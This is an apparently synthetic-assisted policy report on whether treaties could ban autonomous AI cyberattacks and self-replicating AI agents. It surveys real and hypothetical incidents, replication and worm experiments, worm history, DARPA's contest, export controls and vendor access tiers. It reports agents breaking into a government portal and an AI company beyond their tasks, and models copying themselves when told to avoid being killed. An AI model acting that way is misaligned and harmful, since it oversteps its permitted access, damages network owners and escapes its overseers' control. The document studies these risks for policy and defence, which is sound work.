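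The signatories didn't set a figure for "serious financial losses or equivalent harm." A million-dollar loss that a large bank might hardly notice could ruin a small company. They also didn't specify whether the victim's cleanup costs count, whether many small losses add up, or how to put a monetary value on a stolen state secret. Anthropic gave no loss figure for the 2025 campaign, so it is unclear whether the most famous AI-run attack so far would meet the threshold.

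The words "able to" make the threshold harder to apply, because the harm an intrusion causes depends largely on whose computer it is. The agent that ran commands on a statistics server did almost no damage, but the same flaw on a hospital's server might have let it do a great deal. A regulator deciding whether a model is able to cause serious losses therefore has to consider the state of the world's computers as well as the model.

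### Who has to obey

The red line is worded as a limit on AI systems ("no AI system"), but the signatories assigned the duties to states and developers. States would set up regimes to keep "developed or deployed systems" from crossing the lines, and developers would carry the burden of proof. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from IDAIS's later Venice meeting, asks frontier developers to demonstrate to domestic authorities that systems they "develop or deploy" will not cross them. Both texts therefore cover a model that is never released.

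This arrangement is better suited to companies than to militaries. A company answers to a regulator and needs access to foreign markets, and the Beijing signatories wanted to make that access conditional on compliance. A military laboratory sells nothing, and it would have to prove its compliance to its own government.

### Three readings and five cases

Negotiators could read a ban on autonomous cyberattack as a limit on capability, behaviour or unauthorised use. On the capability reading, a system breaches the ban if it could carry out a seriously harmful attack by itself. On the behaviour reading, a system breaches the ban when it carries out such an attack by itself. On the unauthorised-use reading, a person or state breaches the ban by using a system for such an attack without the network owner's consent. The table applies each reading to two real cases and three invented ones.

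| Case | Capability | Behaviour | Unauthorised use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 | Unproven: the model did most of the work, but people had to check its results | No breach: people approved the break-ins | Depends: the owners never consented, but drafters must decide whether 80–90% is "autonomous" and whether stolen secrets are "equivalent harm" |
| An army tests a model on its own replica of a power grid | Breach, if the model disables the replica unaided | No breach: nothing real stops working | No breach: the army owns the replica |
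| A security firm's agent breaks into a bank that hired the firm | Breach, if the agent could do serious damage unaided | No breach, unless the test accidentally causes serious losses | No breach: the bank consented |
| The OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | Probable breach: it broke in unaided, and a more fragile or valuable target would have had more to lose | No breach: the agent acted alone, but the known harm was slight | No breach: nobody used the agent to attack, unless the rule also covers accidents |
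| A company's defence system automatically disables the server that an attack came from, which turns out to be a hospital's | Breach, if the system could do serious damage | Breach, if the hospital suffers serious harm | Breach on the same condition: the hospital never consented |

The entries in the capability column depend only on the model, not on what happened in each case. If the same very capable model were used in all five cases, every case would breach the line, and the bank's tester would be treated the same as the spies. That is hard to defend as a rule about attacks, but it makes some sense as a rule about dangerous objects, since many countries ban private ownership of explosives whatever the owner intends.

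The behaviour reading, by contrast, is too narrow. Probably only the invented hospital case would breach it. The spies would not be in breach because somebody clicked "approve", and the Medicare agent would not be because it could reach nothing very sensitive through the portal. Without the harm threshold, the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions would both be breaches, so drafters who want the rule to cover real incidents would do well to remove the threshold or set it very low.

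Defining an attack as unauthorised use gives the results most people would probably expect in the army, bank and hospital cases. The company in the hospital case would plead self-defence and argue, with some justification, that its system had no way to identify the owner of the server the attackers had hijacked. A treaty could deal with this by confining automatic defences to the defender's own network. The Medicare case is harder to settle under this definition, because the intrusion was wrongful even though the human purpose behind it was innocent.

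### A line that models have already crossed

There is now strong evidence that leading models would breach a ban on the capability itself. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports AISI's results for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, but it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit for 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120, according to figures that Willison quotes. Even these rates, about 17% and 13%, matter because an attacker often needs only one way in.

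Agents then broke into a government portal and an AI company without anyone telling them to. Nobody has called any resulting losses serious. But deleting or encrypting files usually takes less skill than getting to them, and many organisations have weaker defences than Hugging Face. The best models, with their safeguards off, could very likely do serious damage to some of those organisations by themselves. A defender of the line could answer that "able to" should mean able to defeat a well-defended target. The spring results leave some doubt about whether models can do that, but the signatories didn't specify a well-defended target.

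A red line is supposed to be set before anyone crosses it. Once several companies have crossed it, governments can order them to withdraw or retrain models that defenders also use. Or they can move the line to a more advanced capability, perhaps the ability to attack hardened targets, and face the same choice when the next models arrive. Each move would make it harder to believe that the new line was absolute. The experts in London saw a similar difficulty with limits on self-improving AI, where progress is continuous and any threshold looks arbitrary.

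Those experts named autonomous attack planning and execution as an unacceptable risk. But the red lines that The Future Society recorded under the cyber heading were instead about models' access to sensitive data and infrastructure, and secret communication between models. The experts do not seem to have found a satisfactory wording for a ban on the ability to attack.

### Moving the line to release or use

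People who want to keep a red line can reply that it could forbid the release of a capability rather than its existence, as in the red-lines campaign's example. Anthropic has already chosen not to make one model, Mythos Preview, generally available. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe how it instead gave access to firms and organisations that maintain critical software, then in June 2026 to 150 more organisations in fifteen countries.

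Developers' own safety frameworks work similarly, but place the threshold differently. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set a "High" level for models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. The company had to have safeguards ready before releasing such a model. A "Critical" model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, and OpenAI committed to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework based its threshold on whether a model gave people enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's May 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate and set no formal threshold.

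OpenAI's "Critical" level was the closest of these to the Beijing line, but it applied only at a much higher level of capability and called for a pause rather than a ban. Experts in London suggested that regulators could start by measuring whether companies keep to the limits they have already announced. This would be quick, but each company would still choose its own limit and could change it.

The incidents of 2026 are a serious problem for a ban that applies only at public release, because it would have prevented none of them. The OpenAI agents that entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face were running in internal training and tests. Anthropic's four incidents happened during evaluations, as did AISI's. Such a ban would also depart from the Beijing text, which uses the word "developed".

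A ban on use fits the 2025 espionage campaign better, since the attackers used Claude against systems whose owners hadn't agreed. But this was already a crime in most countries, and the attackers got the model's help by lying about their purpose. A ban on use would also not cover the Medicare agent, because its task was to study medical spending. The cybercrime treaties have the same gap because they only require states to punish intentional access.

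A rule that covered these cases would make whoever runs an agent responsible for every network it enters without the owner's consent, regardless of the task, the amount of damage or whether the model is public. This behaviour limit would still allow penetration tests, which owners consent to. Developers would occasionally break the rule by accident, as they would have in 2026, so it would have to work like other safety rules, with penalties, repairs and prompt notice to the victim, rather than as an absolute red line.

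## Banning AI agents that spread by themselves

Whoever runs an agent that breaks into a single network can usually stop it and tell the victim. This becomes much harder once the agent copies itself from machine to machine. Its makers can't confine the harm to a chosen enemy, because they don't know whose computers the copies will reach, and they may be unable to switch the copies off. Both problems arise whatever the makers intend. That makes self-spreading agents the narrowest candidate for a ban, narrower than the Beijing scientists' line, which covered any system able to copy itself without human approval. A ban would also do little to hinder defenders, because penetration testers need agents that can break into a client's network without spreading to strangers' networks.

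### Worms before AI

People have released self-spreading programs for decades, and the makers of the best-known ones often tried to limit them. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm in November 1988 to show how weak network security was. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake the answer, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was far too high, and computers filled up with copies until they stopped working.

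The makers of Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, were much more careful. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), the damaging part of the worm activated only when it found the Siemens control systems used at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet still copied itself to computers in many other countries, but it did little damage there. Few attackers could afford such care, since estimates put the whole operation, including tests on mock centrifuges, at $1–2 billion.

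The two worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, both used a powerful exploit that the NSA had lost control of. The agency had secretly used it for at least five years when a group called the Shadow Brokers published it that April. Both worms spread within months, although a patch was already available. WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom, apparently to raise money for North Korea. About seven hours into the attack, a researcher registered a web address that the worm kept trying to contact, which was his usual way of tracking malicious software. He learned afterwards that each copy stopped encrypting if it could reach the address, so he had halted most of the damage by accident. The reason for this "kill switch" is unknown, though the researcher suspects that the worm got out before it was ready. Some copies kept encrypting files because firewalls blocked them from reaching the address.

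Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, and the worm's designers used the NSA exploit to spread it only within networks. But company networks cross borders. The shipping company Maersk had a Ukrainian accounting program on a single computer in Ukraine, and the worm spread from there to the rest of Maersk's network. The worm also hit companies in Russia.

| Worm | Intended target | Actual spread | Cost | Legal or diplomatic response |
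|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | No particular victim | About 6,000 computers, by a rough guess | $100,000 to $10 million, according to US government auditors | A US court convicted Morris and gave him probation, community service and a fine |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Natanz enrichment plant | About 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran | No reliable damage figure; $3–20 million to write | Iran blamed the US and Israel, which have never formally admitted it; no prosecution for releasing it |
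| WannaCry, 2017 | Anyone who might pay | About 230,000 computers | $1–4 billion; the ransom accounts received about $250,000 | The US, the UK and others blamed North Korea; US charges against a programmer; US and EU sanctions |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Ukraine | About 670,000 computers, a quarter of them outside Ukraine | About $10 billion | The US, the UK and others blamed Russia; US charges against six military intelligence officers; US and EU sanctions |

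The cost estimates for the 2017 worms come from Halstead and Righetti and are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Of the people behind these four worms, only Morris could easily be prosecuted. The suspects in the 2017 cases worked for governments that would not hand them over, and no treaty made it an offence for a state to release a worm.

### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose each infected machine infects R others before its owner cleans it. At R = 2, the first machine infects two, those infect four, and the tenth round adds 2¹⁰ = 1,024 new infections. By then, 2,047 machines have been infected, including the first.

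WannaCry's infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours before the researcher registered the address. In Halstead and Righetti's simplest model, the worm would have spread at that rate from 230,000 computers to 248 million in twelve hours if it had had no kill switch and nobody had installed the patch. They consider this too high, because defenders would have disconnected machines and the worm would increasingly have reached computers it had already infected. Even so, if its makers had made a mistake like Morris's, they would have had only hours to notice it.

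Defenders can stop a worm without protecting every machine. If each infected machine would otherwise infect R others, making a share p of machines immune reduces that number to R(1 − p). The outbreak shrinks once the number falls below 1, which happens when p exceeds 1 − 1/R. At R = 2, more than half of the machines must be immune, and at R = 10, more than 90%. If the worm has only one exploit, a single patch is enough to make a machine immune.

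### What an AI agent adds

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of exploits and fails on any machine that is safe from all of them. An AI agent can examine each new machine for vulnerabilities and try another attack if the first fails.

A single patch is less effective against an agent that can exploit several weaknesses. Suppose R, the average number of machines each copy infects, would be 4 if no machine were immune. If 80% of owners install the patch against a worm with one exploit, R drops to 0.8 and the worm dies out. Now suppose an agent can use any of five weaknesses, and owners have fixed each of them on 80% of machines, independently of the others. Only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of machines are free of all five, so each copy still infects about 2.7 others. To stop the agent, owners would have to fix each weakness on more than 94% of machines. In practice, somewhat more machines would be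 free of all five, because owners who fix one weakness tend to fix the others too. But an agent may know many more than five weaknesses, and some, such as a reused password, have no patch.

A team led from the University of Toronto has built an AI agent that spreads by itself as a computer worm (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). They ran it 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common vulnerabilities. On average it took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20. In some runs the copies reached a seventh generation. The worm also read published advisories and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model was trained. This ability makes delays in patching more dangerous.

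The worm ran on an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI. When it captured a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker devices sent their queries to that machine. No AI company could cut the worm off, because it didn't use any company's service. Guan and colleagues included containment features, left out anything that would help the worm hide, and withheld details of its design.

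The network was easy to infect because every machine had a planted weakness. The worm also spread slowly, taking a week to reach 20 machines, whereas WannaCry reached 230,000 in hours.

### Tests of replication

Researchers had already been testing whether AI systems could copy themselves. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 models, and 11 copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). In a 2025 paper from the same group, Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized Chinese model, succeeded in 70% of attempts, but it started with access to the target machine, so it didn't have to break in.

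RepliBench, a set of tests from UK AISI, splits replication into smaller tasks, such as obtaining computing power, copying out model weights, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. In early 2025, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families. A model that fails these tasks probably can't replicate. But nobody ran them as one sequence, so a model that passes them separately may still fail to combine them.

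The American group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026 in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Each agent was told to break into a vulnerable server, install a working model there and start it. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests, and the researchers excluded runs in which the agent refused the task. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, up from 6% for a model released nine months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. Claude and GPT-5.4 installed a Qwen model rather than themselves because their own weights stay on their developers' servers, so their scores measure how well they can spread a model, not how well they can escape.

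In a separate run, the small Qwen model started in Canada with one instruction and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy broke into the next machine. The researchers ended the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes.

These success rates give a rough estimate of R. At 16 successes in 48 attempts, a copy must attack more than three suitable machines, on average, to produce more than one new copy. A larger Qwen model succeeded in only 6 of 94 attempts at the third step of a chain, so a copy at that step would need to attack about 16. Air and colleagues gave their agents the target's name and used servers with one planted flaw, no active defences and powerful GPUs. They think finding such machines on the real internet is probably the main obstacle.

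*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments on cheap household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A very small model got a copy of an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, whereas GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will also be able to complete it by the end of 2026. The resulting worm might take days to double in number, so ten doublings could take weeks. Defenders would have much more time than they had with WannaCry, but they would have to clean a huge number of devices whose owners rarely update them.

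Most of these experiments measured what agents can do when told to replicate. UK AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, according to Air and colleagues. The outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known techniques than about AI acting on its own. For the next few years, a ban would probably matter most for restraining people who release such agents deliberately.

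### Military agents and the case against a ban

Some of those people may work for governments. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, define a MAICA as a fully autonomous agent that plans and carries out cyber operations. They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed one, but argued that existing AI tools could already handle every stage of an attack except the last, in which the agent decides how and when to do the damage. They said the remaining work was mostly joining the tools together and making them reliable.

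"Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure" predicts that states will build these agents because being able to threaten rivals' power, water and fuel supplies gives a government leverage. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government. Competition would push states to field these agents before testing them fully.

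Dubber and Lazar worry that a state could lose control of its own weapon, either after launching it or because it escapes during development. Unlike a rogue drone, which soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, a rogue MAICA that had copied itself around the world would need neither. It could also split its model across many machines and rebuild any part that defenders removed, so nobody could be sure they had found every piece. The 2026 experiments support the claim about copying but don't test the claim about rebuilding, because each machine that ran the model held a complete copy. Dubber and Lazar concede that slow and unreliable connections would hamper a split model, though they regard that as an engineering problem.

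Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban on AI agents that spread by themselves would work. Offensive cyber tools are cheap and deniable, and they give weak states unusual leverage. Verification is difficult because a state that reveals an exploit to inspectors destroys its value. Code also spreads more easily than nuclear material, as the Shadow Brokers leak showed. Rogue states and criminals would ignore a ban, and it might make defenders complacent. Dubber and Lazar would rather prevent others from acquiring such agents, for example by never giving them to proxy forces, and otherwise rely on defence and resilient infrastructure.

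Most of these objections are persuasive against a ban on developing MAICAs, because a state could develop them in secret on its own machines, but they are weaker against a ban on releasing them. A government can comply with a ban on release without revealing its exploits, and a worm on hundreds of thousands of computers leaves samples for other countries to study. Deniability didn't prevent several governments from blaming Russia for NotPetya. The worry about complacency is speculative, and people still take precautions against acts that are already illegal, such as burglary.

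The point about criminals is harder to answer. Lone hackers released many of the big worms between 1998 and 2005, until better security put such attacks beyond them. Halstead and Righetti think that if hobbyists were able to release a data-destroying worm, at least one almost certainly would in a given year. A ban that binds governments would do little to prevent this, and releasing a worm is already a crime in most countries. The case for the ban therefore depends on the harm that states might do.

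### A minimal ban and three test cases

A ban on the ability to replicate would come too late. The Chinese company Z.ai, which signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, makes the GLM models, one of which completed the sequence in Anthropic's tests. A ban on release is still possible, and it could read:

> No state may release, or let anyone acting for it release, an AI agent that installs itself on computers without their owners' consent and without a person approving each new computer. An agent installs itself on a computer when it puts any program there that lets it keep acting. A state may test such an agent only on isolated computers.

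The second sentence was included because of the Toronto worm, which put only a small program on weak devices and kept the model elsewhere. A rule that covered only the copying of model weights would have missed most of those infections.

The makers of the Stuxnet worm set it to stop spreading in June 2012, two years after its discovery. An AI agent with such a kill date would still breach the draft, and drafters should not exempt it. At WannaCry's pace, an agent could multiply a thousandfold in twelve hours, so a kill date one week away would hardly limit its spread. The date also wouldn't restore files the agent had already destroyed. And the makers would have to be sure that an agent able to write code never removed the date from any of its copies.

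The draft is meant to prevent another NotPetya, but it would not cover NotPetya or Stuxnet, because neither was an AI agent. Drafters could delete "AI" and ban the release of any self-spreading program, which would also spare them from defining an AI agent. But the rule would then prohibit weapons that states have used, and fewer states might sign.

In 2003 a worm called Welchia removed another worm, Blaster, from infected computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself. An AI version might do better, and a government might be tempted to try one during a serious outbreak. The draft would forbid this because the computers' owners hadn't consented. That restriction seems right, since a faulty repair would spread as fast as an attack, and some of the computers might run hospital equipment. Governments also have a slower alternative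 that doesn't require a worm. In 2021 the FBI used a court order to remove intruders' tools from hundreds of American servers without asking the owners first, and nothing it used spread by itself. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch vulnerabilities, which the draft would allow on any network whose owner agreed.

Companies routinely use programs that install themselves on every office computer, and cloud services start extra copies of an application when demand rises. Neither practice breaches the draft, because the machines' owners have agreed. "Owner" would have to include anyone entitled to authorise the use of a machine, such as a customer who rents a server. But then an agent that escaped its developer and paid for its own servers would not breach the draft either, since the hosting company would have consented to the rental. The Beijing line would cover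 that agent, but it would also regulate a great deal of ordinary software.

### Whether states that have used worms would accept it

Most governments would give up little by agreeing to a ban, because states rarely release destructive worms. According to Halstead and Righetti, a worm may also harm its makers or their allies, other governments may retaliate, and a powerful exploit is usually worth more for espionage, which states largely tolerate from one another. Russia suffered significant damage from NotPetya and, as far as Halstead and Righetti know, has not released a worm since. They put the chance that at least one of the most capable states would release a data-destroying worm in a given year at about 3%. The median forecaster they surveyed said 5% and the median expert 35%, though only four experts answered.

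Governments could also sign a ban without admitting to past attacks. Russia denies responsibility for NotPetya, and it could continue to do so while promising not to release self-spreading AI agents in the future.

North Korea has less reason to agree. It has few computers connected to the internet, so a worm is unlikely to do it much harm, and it is already under heavy sanctions. Still, its WannaCry worm brought in very little compared with its targeted thefts, one of which took up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. A worm could also damage China, its main trading partner, and Chinese pressure might restrain North Korea more than a treaty would.

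The United States and Israel might object that the draft would forbid an AI successor to Stuxnet, which is probably the kind of self-spreading weapon a careful state would most want to keep. Natanz kept its control systems off the internet, so Stuxnet had to reach them on removable drives and then find its target without anyone directing it. An AI agent that was out of contact in the same way couldn't get the human approval that the draft requires for each new computer.

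An exception for agents that do damage only on one named target could still let them spread widely. Stuxnet was limited in this way and still reached about 100,000 computers, and an adaptive agent would have to break into many of them by methods its makers had never tested. An exception for wartime would be worse, because it could cover attacks like NotPetya, which Russia released during its conflict with Ukraine.

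## Telling defensive work from offensive work

Most limits on AI cyber agents would hinder defenders more than a ban on self-spreading agents would, because securing computers involves much the same work as breaking into them. Anyone drafting such a limit therefore has to specify which work it covers.

### From one flaw to a patch or a break-in

Suppose a program unpacks compressed files. Each file includes a number that gives the length of the next block of data, and the program mistakenly uses this number without checking it. If the number is too large, the program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside.

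Someone looking for this flaw, whatever their purpose, starts by reading the code or by fuzzing, which is feeding the program huge numbers of damaged files and watching for crashes. They identify the suspicious code and build a file that crashes the program every time. Then they work out why it crashes and whether a more carefully built file could make the program run the sender's commands.

The work diverges only after that. A defender writes a patch, checks that normal files still open and that the crashing file no longer does harm, and distributes the patch. An intruder makes the exploit reliable, picks a victim, gets the victim's computer to open the file, and tries to stay hidden.

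Defensive and offensive work often diverge only after an exploit has been written, because defenders write exploits too. A maintainer with hundreds of crash reports will first repair the flaws that an exploit has shown to be dangerous. According to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The company reported the vulnerabilities and the owners patched them, but an intelligence service could have written the same exploits and kept them. Hiding isn't unique to criminals either, because a red team, which imitates a real attacker to test a client's defences, also has to hide.

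A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and then exploit it on systems that haven't been updated.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Between 2023 and 2025 DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran a contest to test whether AI systems could do the defensive version of this work alone. *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that seven of 42 teams reached the final. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit, and its system ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source software, such as the network analyser Wireshark.

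A system earned up to two points for a "proof of vulnerability", an input that triggers a flaw, for instance by crashing the program. It earned up to six points for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working. The latest answers earned half as much as immediate ones.

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* gives 77% and credits the result to one system instead of all seven. The 77% comes from the results as first announced, 54 of 70, which Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* records. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws.

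The systems found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each successful task cost about $152.

These results show how much defensive and offensive work overlap. The systems repaired about 80% of the planted flaws they found, and the organisers checked the patches by running every team's flaw-triggering inputs against them. A rule that let AI systems write patches but not these inputs would deprive defenders of an important way to check whether a patch works.

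Still, finding flaws and repairing them aren't identical skills. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw that its own system had shown to exist. Zhang and colleagues report that this held back systems that were good at repair but bad at search, and the organisers dropped the requirement. In the final, three of the 11 patches for real flaws came without an input that triggered the flaw. So a model restricted to repair would have some value, though DARPA's programme manager saw signs that finding a flaw helps a system to fix it.

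The contest awarded no points for taking control of a computer, whereas systems in its predecessor, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, wrote exploits against one another as well as patches. The later contest is therefore weak evidence of how well its systems would attack. But DARPA arranged for all seven to be released as open-source software. Anyone who downloads one can keep the part that finds flaws and ignore the part that repairs them, a risk the defence agency evidently thought worth taking.

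### Sorting by technique

The simplest rule would list forbidden techniques, which works in the clearest cases. An earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards blocked writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk because the company judged that these activities had little or no defensive use. It put exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools in a separate category, "high risk dual use". Because dual-use techniques serve both harmful and legitimate purposes, banning them would stop defenders as well as attackers.

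Governments have already tried to regulate hacking tools by technique. In December 2013, the 41 states then in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use technology, added controls related to "intrusion software". They defined it, roughly, as software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections to take or change data, or to make a program follow outside instructions. A main concern was spyware such as FinFisher, which its maker sold to governments.

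The members controlled the platforms that command and deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, as Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who later helped to renegotiate the text, explained in The Hill. If they had controlled the software, anyone crossing a border with an infected laptop might have needed a licence.

The term "technology" caused much of the trouble because in export law it includes know-how. If a researcher in Texas found a flaw in a German company's product and wrote to the company explaining how to exploit it, she would be exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Under the 2013 wording, she might have needed a licence before she could tell the company what to repair.

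When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply the controls in May 2015, it received what Learn Export Compliance calls a "deluge" of comments. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the department that the wording was overbroad and vague, that its attempts at clarification had fixed neither problem, and that the rule would damage American defence companies and researchers. Just Security described the drafting problem as covering tools like FinFisher without also covering vulnerability information or automatic updaters. Updaters also change a program from outside and may have to get past its protections. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) raised a further concern about defenders who share the software that controls botnets (networks of hijacked computers) in order to shut them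 down.

American negotiators went back to the other Wassenaar members but failed to get the changes they wanted in December 2016. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes the exceptions they won a year later. The members exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure", which means telling those responsible for fixing a flaw about it, or for "cyber incident response", such as sending another company's security team the details of an attack. They also excluded software that only delivers updates with the authorisation of the computer's owner or administrator.

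Command and delivery platforms remained subject to export controls. So did the know-how for developing intrusion software when exported for purposes other than disclosure or incident response, such as selling a new method of attack to a foreign police force. The United States brought its own version of the controls into force only in 2022. Exporters still needed guidance, and *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers how to classify technology sent for disclosure or incident response.

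The members started with a technical definition and could make it workable only by adding tests of purpose and consent, which took four years. A description of an exploit can go freely to the company that will repair the flaw, but the same description may need a licence if the recipient means to use it. A technical definition of a dangerous AI cyber agent would probably need similar exceptions, and the systems it described would have changed several times before negotiators agreed on those exceptions.

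### Sorting by authorisation

A penetration test differs from a break-in because the owner has consented to it, and OpenAI's current rules rely on that consent. They define cyber abuse to include dual-use work done with malicious intent, "without proper authorization" or beyond the permission given. Consent is clearly the right test for hired testers, but a model has no access to the contract and has to rely on what the user tells it or on checks that someone else has made.

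Consent is a less useful test at the research stage. Anyone is allowed to attack a copy of a browser on their own laptop, but an exploit they develop there will also work on millions of other people's computers.

Active defence, in which a defender acts on other people's machines to stop an attack, is hard to classify by whether the owner consented. Police who take over a botnet may order the hijacked computers to remove the malicious program. The owners haven't agreed, and most don't know their computers are infected, but hardly anyone would call the police attackers. A treaty could accept a court order in place of the owner's consent, as American law did when the FBI cleaned up hundreds of servers in 2021. Each state would then rely on other states' courts, some of which approve whatever the government asks.

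Intelligence collection makes the difficulty worse, because spies have their own government's authority but not the consent of the system's owner. A rule that required the owner's consent would forbid every such break-in, including one into a criminal gang's server to warn the next victims, and states that spy on one another are unlikely to accept it. If a government's authority were enough, a treaty on state conduct would forbid almost nothing.

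The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, avoids this choice. It concerns commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, the hacking tools and services that companies sell. According to Lawfare, these all involve remote access "without authorisation". The participants distinguish responsible use from irresponsible use. They don't conclude that the tools themselves are illegitimate, since police forces and intelligence agencies buy them.

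According to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025), representatives of 45 states and international organisations met in Paris on 3 and 4 April 2025, and 25 states endorsed a code of practice. Belgium had joined them by October. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) describes the code as "voluntary and non-binding". Its recommendations cover how states regulate companies that sell cyber intrusion tools, how they buy from those companies and how they use what they buy.

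The Pall Mall code therefore covers more than the Wassenaar control, which applies only when something crosses a border. A government that buys spyware from a domestic company and uses it on its own citizens exports nothing, but the code still covers its conduct. The Wassenaar control has more force, because members put it into national law and exporters can go to prison for ignoring it. Neither was meant to limit the tools that a government builds for itself.

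Another weakness, according to critics quoted by The Record, is that the companies taking part, such as NCC Group and Thales, weren't the vendors causing concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that the organisers have since consulted on a second code, for industry. Companies that sell to anyone will have little reason to sign it, although careful companies will find it easy to do so.

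### Sorting by target

A rule can also protect certain computers from attack, whatever the tool and whoever uses it. This works well for hospitals because shutting down an intensive care unit is wrong in any case, so nobody has to decide whether the attacker's software was intrusion software or how autonomous the agent was.

A software flaw has no target until someone uses it. OpenAI's models found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, which hospitals, ministries and criminals all use. An inspector could not have told from that research whom it was aimed at. Sensitive targets also need the most thorough testing, so a model that refused to work on anything resembling a power grid would be useless to the grid's own red team.

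Classifying tools by their targets works no better for spying. Police may use spyware on a kidnapper's phone, and a security service may use the same product on an opposition leader's. Freedom House lists members of the European Parliament, British officials and American diplomats among the people watched with commercial spyware. States could in principle agree on a list of protected people, but each would have to give up spying on the foreign officials it most wants to monitor.

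### Sorting by user

Since defensive and offensive techniques overlap and a model can't tell whether a system's owner has consented, AI developers have started checking who the customer is. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy and the level of access, as well as on the model. OpenAI began offering this form of trusted access in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Anthropic followed in April with a limited release of Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, and a separate programme for security professionals, which it widened in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cyber work and that approved customers face fewer blocks.

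The table sets out the tiers from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak rules, as they stood at the beginning of December 2026.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID; business checks for organisations |
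| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Proof of testing work; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Tests of critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Review together with the US government; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Organisations and adult individuals | Review of identity and intended use |
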